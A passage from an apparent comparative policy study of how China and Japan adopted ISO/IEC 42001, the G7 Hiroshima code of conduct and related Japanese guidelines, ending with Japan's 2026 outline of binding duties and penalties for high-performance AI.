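| Potter: selective adaptation | Officials keep what they can combine with Party and state policy | Officials keep what they can combine with voluntary guidance | Officials adopt conflicting provisions without altering them |
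| Erie and Lin: people shop for law | Identifiable drafters combine several foreign models | Identifiable officials choose among G7, EU and American texts | One donor's text prevails although nobody compared the alternatives |
| Kanda and Milhaupt: legal and economic fit | A standard stays unused unless a regulator or customer has a use for it | The same; a dormant rule may revive when conditions change | Companies or courts rely heavily on a standard that fits neither the law nor the economy |
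| Haley: institutions before culture | Compliance follows the CAC's powers and the cost of refusal | Compliance follows the ministries' influence over a company | Conduct stays the same after powers and costs change substantially |

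## ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors in China and Japan

The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was the international instrument that China and Japan were most likely to adopt unchanged. Standards bodies have an established procedure for adopting such texts in full, compliance is voluntary, and the standard takes no power from any ministry or industry. Under Kahn-Freund's theory, nobody in either country had much reason to resist it.

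### What the standard requires

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 builds an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it controls its own work with AI. It first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, and staff carry out two kinds of assessment:

- **Risk assessment.** Staff identify what could go wrong and judge how likely and how serious it would be. Managers decide which risks to reduce and which to accept.
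- **Impact assessment.** Staff examine what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC lists this step, in *What is an AIMS?*, among the features that distinguish an AIMS from other management systems.

The organisation then chooses controls, specific measures against the risks it has found. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (郡司, 2026), a set of slides by ISMS-AC assessor Tetsuya Gunji. They cover areas such as data governance and the testing of AI systems. An organisation may leave out a control if it records why. Its own auditors check the management system at planned intervals, senior managers review the results, and staff correct what has failed.

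Suppose a bank plans a chatbot to answer questions about loans. The impact assessment might show that wrong answers would harm customers already in debt the most. The bank could test the chatbot before launch, provide a human contact for difficult cases and log complaints. An outside auditor would look for evidence that staff ran the tests and managers acted on the complaints, but would not test the chatbot's answers.

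A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore covers an organisation's procedures, not the safety of a model, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

### The Chinese and Japanese versions

The catalogue entry *人工智能 管理体系* (2022) ("Artificial intelligence: Management system") dates the start of China's work on its version to 30 December 2022, almost a year before ISO and IEC published the international standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards administration issued the Chinese version, GB/T 45081-2024, on 28 November 2024, and it took effect the same day.

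A bookseller's catalogue page, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), includes a draft English translation of the standard's foreword. The translation describes the Chinese text as "equivalent" to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, with "minimal editorial changes". This is a loose rendering of the foreword's statement that the standard is an identical adoption. The only change listed is that the title omits "Information technology" to match other Chinese standards.

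Japan followed nine months later, when the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry established JIS Q 42001:2025 on 20 August 2025. According to the preface to the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42001：2025* (2025), the drafters left the technical content and structure unchanged. Japanese standards use this wording for identical adoption. The only national additions are explanatory notes, marked with a dotted underline to distinguish them from the international text.

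Neither country is unusual in this, as the catalogue entry for the IEC text also lists the Danish, Swedish and Norwegian versions as identical. Japan later added two companion standards on 20 August 2026. JSA's *JIS Q 42005：2026* (2026) is the Japanese version of a standard on impact assessment, and JSA's *JIS Q 42006：2026* (2026) is the Japanese version of ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to the bodies that audit AI management systems.

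### How an audit works

A company can declare for itself that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, or a customer can check. Certification means that an independent body does the checking. Its value depends on whether the certifier is competent and impartial, so other organisations check the certifier:

1. An accreditation body assesses certification bodies. It must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another.
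2. A certification body audits organisations. It must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. The scope statement from ISO (2025) gives the aim as showing these bodies' "competence, consistency and reliability".
3. The organisation seeking the certificate must meet ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42006 matters because an experienced information security auditor may know little about how training data or later updates affect a model. In Japan's scheme, separate bodies also certify and register individual auditors, according to ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*.

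Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the organisation's policy, scope and assessments and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must deal with any serious failing before it receives a certificate, and the people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit.

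The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit to examine part of the system, and they carry out a fuller audit before renewal. They also follow up on earlier failings and review changes, such as a new AI product within the certificate's scope.

### Accreditors and certificates in each country

ISMS-AC, a private non-profit association, is the accreditation body for Japan's AIMS scheme. It opened accreditation on 8 July 2025, the day after ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and accredited its first two certification bodies on 14 January 2026. Gunji compares this with 23 accreditations by three American accreditors and six by South Korea's.

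China's accreditor is the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS). Sun Boyang (孙) of People's Daily Online reported in *业界:人工智能国际标准认证认可实践日趋深入* that CNAS was following ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 while ISO and IEC were still drafting them. It is unclear whether CNAS now accredits bodies that certify AI management systems (AIMS). Gunji's list of eleven accreditors that had started or were piloting this work by March 2026 includes none from China.

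Chinese certifiers also need state permission to operate. Under a 2022 notice from SAMR (市场监管总局), *关于在全国范围内推进认证机构资质审批“证照分离”改革的公告*, officials decide an application within 20 working days. In fields outside the state-run certification schemes, an applicant may instead sign a promise to meet the conditions and receive approval on the spot.

China's Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) supervises certifiers. If it has not issued certification rules for a field, a certifier may write its own and file them. CNCA's draft notice on filing, 认监委 (2021), would bar rules that harm national security or conflict with mandatory standards. A later draft, 国家认监委 (2023), was meant to strengthen CNCA's management of such rules.

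Companies in both countries obtained certificates before these arrangements were complete. The China Quality Certification Centre gave its first AIMS certificate to Alibaba Cloud on 28 August 2024 (CQC, 2024), three months before China issued its national version and more than ten months before the auditors' standard appeared. In Japan, the technology company NTT DATA received its certificate from the Japanese arm of TÜV Rheinland, a German company, in November 2025, two months before ISMS-AC accredited anyone. Gunji's other two Japanese examples, Godot and i-PRO, also used certifiers from foreign groups.

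There is no readily available total of AIMS certificates for either country. Information security certification gives an idea of how far voluntary certification can spread in Japan. Certificates under ISMS-AC's information security scheme grew from 144 at the end of fiscal 2002 to 8,435 by 6 March 2026.

Exporters would gain most from certificates that foreign customers accept. Asia-Pacific accreditors agreed in July 2024 to add AIMS certification to their mutual recognition arrangement, under which members treat certificates from one another's accredited certifiers as equivalent. Gunji urges Japan to prepare for this quickly.

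### How governments refer to the standard

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted ISO/IEC 42001 within a month of its publication. In *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024), METI told organisations they could use the standard to build reliable management systems.

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) is the Japanese government's main guideline under the AI Promotion Act. It encourages businesses to use international standards, but names ISO/IEC 42001 only in two footnotes. The first gives it as an example. The second describes a management system based on it as one possible way to control AI risks, alongside reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, and suggests that companies that publicise such work may gain a competitive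 advantage. The guideline neither requires a certificate nor offers any legal benefit for holding one.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government set up in February 2024, is just as restrained. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 "useful to refer to" and places them among private-sector guidelines. Two ISMS-AC representatives take part in J-AISI's subgroup on conformity assessment, and J-AISI published the subgroup's first annual report, *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), in April. Japanese officials may therefore give certification a larger role later, but they did not do so in the December guideline.

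Chinese agencies issued the national version of ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no clear sign that any regulator requires a certificate to release an AI service. The Cyberspace Administration of China joined three other agencies in a plan for AI standards, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), so it has a say in which standards the country develops. However, its filing procedure for generative AI relies on tests of a model's output.

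### Paperwork and dangerous capabilities

Critics argue that management standards reward paperwork and can leave daily work unchanged, as Meyer and Rowan found of respected organisational structures in general. Research on ISO 14001, the older environmental management standard, is mixed. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Olivier Boiral, 2007) described certified organisations that kept up the system largely for show. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and estimated that joining ISO 14001 reduced their emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for comparable evidence, and AI risk is harder to measure than pollution.

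The gap is wider for frontier AI. A highly capable model might help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, but ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes no test for either ability. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could discover a dangerous capability, accept the risk after a documented discussion and still conform, provided that it broke no law. It could also release several models between yearly audits.

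A certificate may cover much less of a company's work than a customer could easily assume from seeing its name in a list of certificate holders. Kyohei Fushida of NTT DATA explained in a 2026 lecture that the company's certificate covers the development and supply of one product, a generative AI assistant.

Fushida defends the effort on business grounds, saying NTT DATA regards AI governance as a "driver" of its AI business, not a "brake". Gunji calls the standard a practical tool for carrying out Japan's AI policy and a bridge between Japanese guidelines and foreign regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, by the British accreditor UKAS, similarly presents the standard as a practical framework for managing risk and showing responsible use. All three have an interest in certification, since accreditors depend on it for income and NTT DATA sells the certified product.

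None of this answers the point about dangerous capabilities. A better defence is that management systems and capability tests serve different purposes. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone in the company must be responsible for reading the result and have the authority to delay the release. An audit can check whether such a person exists and has used that authority. On this view, a certificate is useful alongside capability tests, but it would be misleading to treat it as a substitute for them.

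Fumio Shimpo (新保), a law professor at Keio University, proposes combining the two approaches in *AI 規正論 2.0*, through an "integrated certification" that would examine the product as well as the organisation's management. In slides on the same idea, Shimpo (2025) argues that Japan should stop relying on voluntary compliance alone. He wants a statute to support the scheme, a dedicated committee to oversee AI, and technical rules that companies would in practice have to meet to sell their products. He expects this to suit Japan because its companies have long experience of management certificates for quality, privacy and information security.

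His proposal would close the gap only if the product tests covered dangerous capabilities. His research so far concerns cybernetic avatars, which are robots or virtual figures that people operate remotely, so it offers little evidence about frontier models.

### Who decided

China's standards administration gave the work to its information technology committee, TC 28, rather than the cybersecurity committee, TC260. An electronics standards institute under the industry ministry headed the list of drafters, which included Huawei, Ant, iFLYTEK, Alibaba Cloud and a certification company, Beijing CESI Certification. The drafters thus probably included companies that would buy certificates and one that would sell them.

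In Japan, the Information Processing Society of Japan drafted the Japanese version of ISO/IEC 42001. A ten-person committee of the Japanese Standards Association then considered the draft. Its members came from Hitachi, NEC, universities, a consumer organisation and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japanese experts had helped to write the original international standard. The national research institute AIST (2025) describes Japan's participation in the international committee, and Shimpo credits Japan with a leading role in several of its working groups.

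The Chinese and Japanese drafters both adopted every requirement in the international standard. This fits Watson's view that lawmakers copy a respected text when they can, but it is an easy test of his theory because World Trade Organization rules generally require national standards bodies to base their work on international standards, including those close to completion.

The two countries differ more in who controls the auditors. In Japan, ISMS-AC applies international requirements, and the government has so far left certification to the market. In China, CNCA can set the terms of certification itself, as it did for quality management in *质量管理体系认证规则* (2025). Those rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover the process from application to renewal audit. They also require certification to fit national economic and social development, according to the summary *CNCA Issues New Version of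 the Rules for Quality Management System Certification* (2025). If CNCA issued similar rules for AI, it could give ISO/IEC 42001 a new function in China without changing the text of GB/T 45081.

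## The Hiroshima code of conduct and Japan's voluntary guidelines

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists dangers specific to frontier AI, such as models that help people build weapons or that copy themselves. Japan also had more influence over the code than over the ISO standard, because it held the G7 presidency when the members wrote the text in 2023. Japanese ministries then had to decide how to apply the code at home.

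### Japanese principles abroad, foreign principles in Japan

By then, Japanese officials had been promoting their ideas on AI abroad for years. In April 2016, at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, Japan proposed principles for AI research and development. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) later drafted guidelines for international discussion. On 29 March 2019, a government council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are based on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Two months later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles.

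Foreign texts then influenced Japanese ones. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the current version of Japan's main guidelines for companies, explains that the drafters restructured the 2019 principles in line with foreign ones, including the OECD's. The Hiroshima code also builds on the OECD principles, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Much of what Japan received from the G7 was therefore already familiar to its officials. But general ideas such as transparency and accountability were widespread by 2019, and nobody can credit them to one country.

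G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 to work out international rules for generative AI. Their governments published the code that October and a wider policy framework on 1 December. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* lists the framework's four parts:

- an OECD report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI
- twelve guiding principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI
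- the code, which turns eleven of those principles into more detailed instructions for developers
- joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content.

Japan then looked for supporters outside the G7. In May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, which had grown to 60 by December 2025.

### The eleven actions

The code calls on developers of advanced AI to take eleven actions:

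1. Find, assess and reduce risks before and after release, partly through independent outside testing.
2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what a system can do, what it cannot do and how people should use it.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
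6. Protect models against intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety.
9. Work on global problems such as climate change and health.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Control the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action matters most for frontier AI. It directs developers' attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that could set off a chain reaction across a whole city. The G7 members did not specify how to test for any of these dangers or when a risk becomes too high.

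The code's preamble sets a general limit: organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It also allows each jurisdiction to implement the code's actions in its own way. CSIS concluded in 2024 that the code was too unspecific to give developers much practical guidance.

### The OECD reporting framework

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations were following the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025. It covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.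 Organisations must answer every question and renew their reports each year. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

Nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff confirm only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions and supplied working links. Organisations that complete a report appear on a public list under the name "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

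Nineteen organisations took part in the first publication, in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The Japanese government counted 24 by December. As of 30 November 2026, the OECD listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, many of which had reported twice. Nine of the 25 reports in the first round came from Japanese companies, and so did eight of the 35 published in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea reported in both rounds. The list contains no organisations from China or from two G7 members, Britain and Italy.

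The framework is also moving away from its original focus on the most advanced developers. Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, has separate questions for companies that train models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD wants more small and medium-sized companies to report. These changes should make the reports more useful to ordinary businesses, but more of the reports will contain little about the safety of frontier models.

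### The AI Guidelines for Business

METI and MIC published the first version of the AI Guidelines for Business less than six months after the code. The ministries sorted companies into developers, providers (which build AI into products and services) and business users. They said they avoided binding rules because legislation takes effect too slowly to keep up with the technology and because detailed obligations might discourage innovation.

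Their alternative is agile governance, which means continuously revising rules and internal controls as technology and society change. A company first analyses the risks and benefits of an AI system. It then sets its own goals, designs a management system to meet them, runs that system and evaluates the results. When external circumstances change, it repeats the analysis and may change its goals.

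Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, with the goal of treating men and women equally. If monitoring shows that an update has introduced a bias, staff correct the software. If a new law or a public controversy raises expectations about older applicants, managers revise the goal. The ministries likewise revise their own guidelines, which they call a "living document". Version 1.2, which they issued on 31 March 2026, added material on AI agents and on "physical AI", such as robots that act on what their sensors detect. The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, reports that the update also reorganised and expanded the account of AI risks.

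Agile governance works best when mistakes are visible and companies can correct them, as with biased software for ranking applicants. It is less suited to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear sign of failure could be an attack. Another goal of the method is to keep risks at a level "acceptable to stakeholders", but most of the people at risk from such an attack would have no contact with the developer.

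The guidelines include the Hiroshima texts in two places. Part 2 contains the twelve principles for all AI actors. Part 3, on developers, reproduces the eleven actions with their explanations, including the passage on weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models. The English version of Part 3 copies the G7's document so literally that it keeps page numbers in the middle of sentences, and one passage appears to recommend working with "8 Standards Development Organizations".

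The ministries, however, gave less weight to the detailed actions for frontier developers and extended the general principles to more companies. The G7 called on organisations to "abide by" the actions, whereas under the Japanese guidelines developers of advanced systems "are encouraged to refer to" them. The reprint also omits the preamble, including its sentence about systems that pose substantial risks. The wording is firmer for the twelve principles, which businesses "should act in accordance with". The G7 wrote these principles for advanced AI systems, but the ministries address them to companies involved with any AI system.

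### The AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the Act as a response to low investment. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 ranked Japan twelfth for private AI investment, and the government wanted Japan to become the "most AI-friendly country".

The Act's provisions on business cover any company that plans to develop AI, sell it or build it into its operations. These companies are responsible for actively using AI to become more efficient and innovative, and for cooperating with government measures. FPF considers cooperation the only direct obligation on business and reads it as a duty to make efforts, although its summary relies on a machine translation.

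Article 13 provides for national guidelines in line with international norms. The Diet thus made borrowing from these norms an official method of regulation, and left the government to choose which ones to follow and how closely. Officials can update the guidelines without a new statute when an international text changes.

The Act also allows the government to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice. According to FPF, Japanese news outlets expected the government to be able to name companies publicly in serious cases. For AI, these powers largely give administrative guidance, the long-standing practice described earlier, a basis in statute. The Prime Minister chairs the new Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters and every other minister belongs to it, so a request for information can carry more authority than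 one from a single ministry.

South Korea, a neighbouring country with ambitions similar to Japan's, chose binding rules. Its AI law, passed in December 2024, supports industry but also sets specific duties for "high-impact" systems and allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000).

### The guideline of 19 December 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters addressed its Article 13 guideline to national and local government, research institutes, businesses (including overseas companies) and citizens. The guideline lists ten elements to consider, from human-centricity and safety to fair competition and innovation. Under the guideline, businesses should pay particular attention to five subjects: governance, transparency, safety, continuity of service after a failure, and the interests of people whose data AI developers use.

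The Headquarters declined to provide a single definition or standard of appropriate conduct. It reasoned that risks change with the technology, new ones may appear, and society's tolerance for risk may change. Each organisation should respond at a level that suits its size, its position and the risks its AI poses. This spares a small organisation the precautions expected of a frontier developer, but it also makes a breach almost impossible to prove, since a company can argue that its own level was suitable. The guideline is more useful as a list of subjects for officials to raise with companies.

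The main text refers only to "international norms" and "international standards". The code and ISO/IEC 42001 are named only in the footnotes, as examples.

The code influenced the guideline's wording more than these references suggest. A footnote on risk describes "diverse" internal and independent external testing through a combination of methods such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The code's first action contains almost the same phrase. The code includes such testing in the action itself, while the guideline calls it "desirable". The guideline also omits the list of dangers that the testing was meant to uncover. It mentions cyberattacks and other crimes but not biological weapons or self-copying models.

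The table compares the three texts on testing, public information and training data. Its middle column covers the ministries' own provisions for developers, which accompany the reprinted code.

| Subject | Hiroshima code (2023) | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2 (2026) | December 2025 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety | Internal and independent outside tests at several stages, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models | Requirements for performance in unexpected conditions and for limiting risks such as loss of control over a robot | Internal and independent outside tests are "desirable" |
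| Public information | A report on every significant new release, including the results of red teaming | Timely information for "relevant stakeholders" on foreseeable risks and remedies; developers need not disclose all their records | Information that users need for proper use, such as the system's limits and prohibited actions |
| Training data and intellectual property | Developers are "encouraged" to adopt safeguards | Lawful handling of data throughout the system's life | Show the sources behind outputs, answer requests about training data as far as possible, and work towards returning benefits to rights holders |

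The last row shows that the Japanese drafters went beyond the code in places. On intellectual property, they asked companies whose AI has a significant social impact to help return benefits to rights holders. They also added the provision on continuity of service. Both additions concern problems that Japanese businesses and creators already face, whereas the omitted dangers come mainly from frontier models, whose developers are mostly foreign.

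### Why companies might comply without penalties

One incentive is reputation. MIC and METI warn companies that they may lose business if society judges their efforts inadequate. Some companies that reported to the OECD wanted to show that they followed international norms, and others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports. Several added that taking part had improved communication among their technical, legal and executive teams. Six of the nine Japanese companies in the first round (Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten) voluntarily reported again in 2026.

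Public procurement is another incentive. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline on how its agencies should buy and use generative AI, and its drafters took the AI Guidelines for Business into account. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that the government approved a stricter version on 12 June 2026. A supplier that ignores voluntary guidance may therefore face some of the same ideas as requirements when it sells to the government. The effect depends on how much a company sells to the state, so it will be weak for a foreign developer with few government contracts in Japan.

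CSIS suggests that a voluntary code can also gain force through private law. Companies can write it into contracts, and courts may consider it when they decide who is liable for harm. If a Japanese company released a model without testing it and the model injured someone, the victim's lawyers could cite the code as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. CSIS cites no court ruling to support this, and the code's general wording would give the defence plenty of room to argue. The victim would also have to show that testing would have prevented the injury.

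### Why they might not

The same reports also provide evidence on the other side. They contain what companies chose to say about themselves, and companies with poor practices had little reason to volunteer. Reputation also encourages good practice only if customers can tell it from bad practice. The OECD found that differences among the organisations sometimes made their reports hard to compare, and participants strongly objected to any ranking because they feared it would penalise honest companies. But without some comparison, publishing a report poses little risk to a careless company's reputation.

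Organisations also fall short of the code in practices that outsiders can see. The seventh action calls for reliable ways to identify AI-generated content where technically feasible. Most of the first 20 organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger companies were testing watermarks and similar tools, and few had adopted them.

Many pledges to report remain unfulfilled too. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete a report. Only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's list at the end of November. Those missing included Amazon, France's Mistral AI, SoftBank and the Tokyo developer Preferred Networks. The last two had last reported in April 2025. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may just be late. But filling in a questionnaire is much easier than delaying a dangerous model,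 so the missing reports raise some doubt about whether companies would keep harder voluntary commitments.

The evidence for compliance is therefore strongest for large, established Japanese companies and for disclosure. It does not show that engineers test models differently because of the code. The Japanese government also seems to have doubts about compliance, at least for the most capable models, since in November 2026 it outlined binding duties with penalties for those models.

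### What Japan took, what it changed and who decided

Japan copied the eleven actions in full into a guideline, then adapted the ideas more freely in the December text, which has a statutory basis. This suited the ministries because the reprint showed G7 partners that Japan was applying the code it had championed, while the looser December text let each company decide how much to do. Kahn-Freund's theory fits the adaptation, which weakened or removed the passages most able to constrain a developer. It explains the reprint less well, because companies are only "encouraged to refer to" the reprint, so it threatened nobody and met no resistance.

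Halliday and Carruthers' idea of repeated rounds explains the longer history better. Japan took proposals to the G7 from 2016, revised its domestic principles to match the OECD's, led the drafting of the Hiroshima code and then brought the code into its domestic guidelines. The OECD later extended the reporting framework to companies that use AI, which resembles the wide scope of Japan's guidelines but does not show that the OECD borrowed from them. The OECD describes the extension as building on the framework's first year, and it tested the new version with organisations from seven countries.

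G7 governments negotiated the code, and the OECD designed the questionnaire at their request. In Japan, MIC and METI consulted academics, companies and consumer groups before reprinting the code's eleven actions and choosing the verb "refer". The Diet decided that national guidelines should follow international norms but carry no penalties. The Prime Minister and the rest of the Cabinet, sitting as the Strategic Headquarters, approved the December guideline and instructed ministries to bring Japan's other AI guidelines into line with it.

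## Japan's 2026 plan for binding duties on high-performance AI

On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act, which had been fully in force for less than fifteen months. Providers of highly capable AI services would have to guard against a few severe dangers, such as cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Guidelines and existing laws would continue to govern all other AI. Jiji Press reported that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

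### From voluntary rules to penalties

Binding rules for frontier AI were under discussion in Tokyo by February 2024, when four lawyers and a professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) compared European, American and Chinese policy in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024). They described all three as moving towards legal regulation of frontier models and asked whether Japan needed it too.

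The government chose a lighter approach. In December 2024 its expert panel advised legislating only where officials could not expect companies to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The official summary by the two bodies responsible, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, proposed guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process, state inquiries and advice to companies. CSIS (2025) described Japan as "hitting the brakes on the race to regulate AI". The Act of May 2025 followed the panel's advice.

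Concern about cyberattacks then grew. On 19 December 2025, the day the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its voluntary guideline, an LDP subcommittee called for urgent action on attacks carried out with AI. Its proposal, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), urged the government to strengthen J-AISI's cybersecurity work and to have developers worldwide submit frontier models to the institute before release. Concern increased in 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

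Japan's reliance on foreign technology made the problem harder. 鶴岡 (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, a set of slides from the economy ministry, put the country's 2024 deficit in digital trade at 6.7 trillion yen. The figure reflects services such as cloud computing, video streaming and online advertising, so it does not measure dependence on foreign AI models. But the slides warn that the deficit could grow if Japan came to rely entirely on foreign AI. The LDP subcommittee's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0"), published on 19 May, called for a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", and from arguing over how strict regulation should be to designing trust.

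Under the 2025 Act, officials could ask a foreign developer about its model, but the developer could decline to answer. The working group that later drafted the new rules recorded that certain businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16 of the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the group's outline. The group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. The refusals gave the government a reason to legislate that was consistent with its 2024 advice, since voluntary cooperation had failed in at least some cases.

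Japan remained open to voluntary rules for AI. The government revised its AI Basic Plan in July 2026, after a June draft that aimed to spread AI throughout society. In August, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*, a government panel broadly approved a non-binding code on training data and intellectual property, under which companies either comply or publicly explain why they do not. Advisers on deregulation had meanwhile become more open to new rules. 落合, 中室 and colleagues (2026), seven members of the government's regulatory reform council, argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* that reform should include creating or strengthening rules where the risk justifies it.

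### Thirty days of drafting

The Cabinet Office's working group first met on 28 October 2026. Its chair was Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, and its six other members came from universities, law firms, an AI company and the business federation Keidanren. Three of the seven, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had written the LDP draft of 2024.

Members said at the first meeting that Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others. They pointed out that part of it applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, which may be too late for a dangerous model. Some also raised the possibility of emergency orders and of punishing a dangerous act without a warning first. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises the minutes.

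At the second meeting, on 11 November, Cabinet Office staff proposed a narrow scope for legislation. They saw a strong need for it only where AI above a certain level of capability poses one of a short list of severe risks. A shop's chatbot that gives wrong advice about refunds and a frontier model that reproduces a copyrighted text would both stay under existing laws and guidelines.

Two days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had told an AI security meeting hosted by the French government that Japan was reviewing the Act and related rules. The working group had begun its review twelve days before the meeting. Japan did not sign the meeting's outcome document, so the bill does not carry out a promise made there.

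The working group circulated an outline on 18 November, and the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of the bill nine days later.

### Which services the bill would cover

One of the drafters' two tests is capability. The bill would apply to AI able to play a central part in causing severe harm. The drafters mention the computing power used in training as a possible measure but give no figure, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that compiled several press reports on the outline of 27 November. Members of the working group had warned that a threshold based on computing power alone would miss some dangerous models, because developers would need less computing power over time. They wanted tests of what a model can do as well.

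The other test is use in Japan. A foreign service with a certain level of use in the country would fall under the law, but the drafters have not said how many users that means. Services with no expected users in Japan and no other link to the country would be exempt.

This second test, the number of Japanese users, has more to do with jurisdiction than with safety. The working group wanted providers to be able to tell that Japanese law applied to them. But a criminal abroad could attack a Japanese hospital with the help of a model that nobody in Japan uses, and the test does not measure that danger.

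The working group also considered exempting specialised services with little potential for harm. It was wary of placing the full duties on companies that only build another developer's model into their products, because it thought the provider of the underlying AI was better placed to make it safe. The bill would not penalise people who use AI, according to a Kyodo News report carried by Sina, *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

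### Safety duties and incident reports

Providers would have to take measures so that their AI refuses to explain, for example, how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent unintended behaviour such as breaking into another company's servers. Infobae, citing *Seoul Economic Daily*, adds that providers would have to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities.

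The government would put the technical details in guidelines, which it can revise as models change. The binding general duty would then depend on non-binding guidelines for much of its content. China uses recommended standards in a similar way, but there is no evidence that the Japanese drafters took the arrangement from China. The working group's list of items for the statute does not include approval before release.

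A provider would have to notify the government when it finds serious harm or a concrete risk of it. This goes further than the part of Article 16 that applies only after an infringement has occurred. The deadline for notification is still undecided.

### Recommendation, order and penalty

If officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate, they would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, they could order it to act. A company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed such an order or refused a demand for a report.

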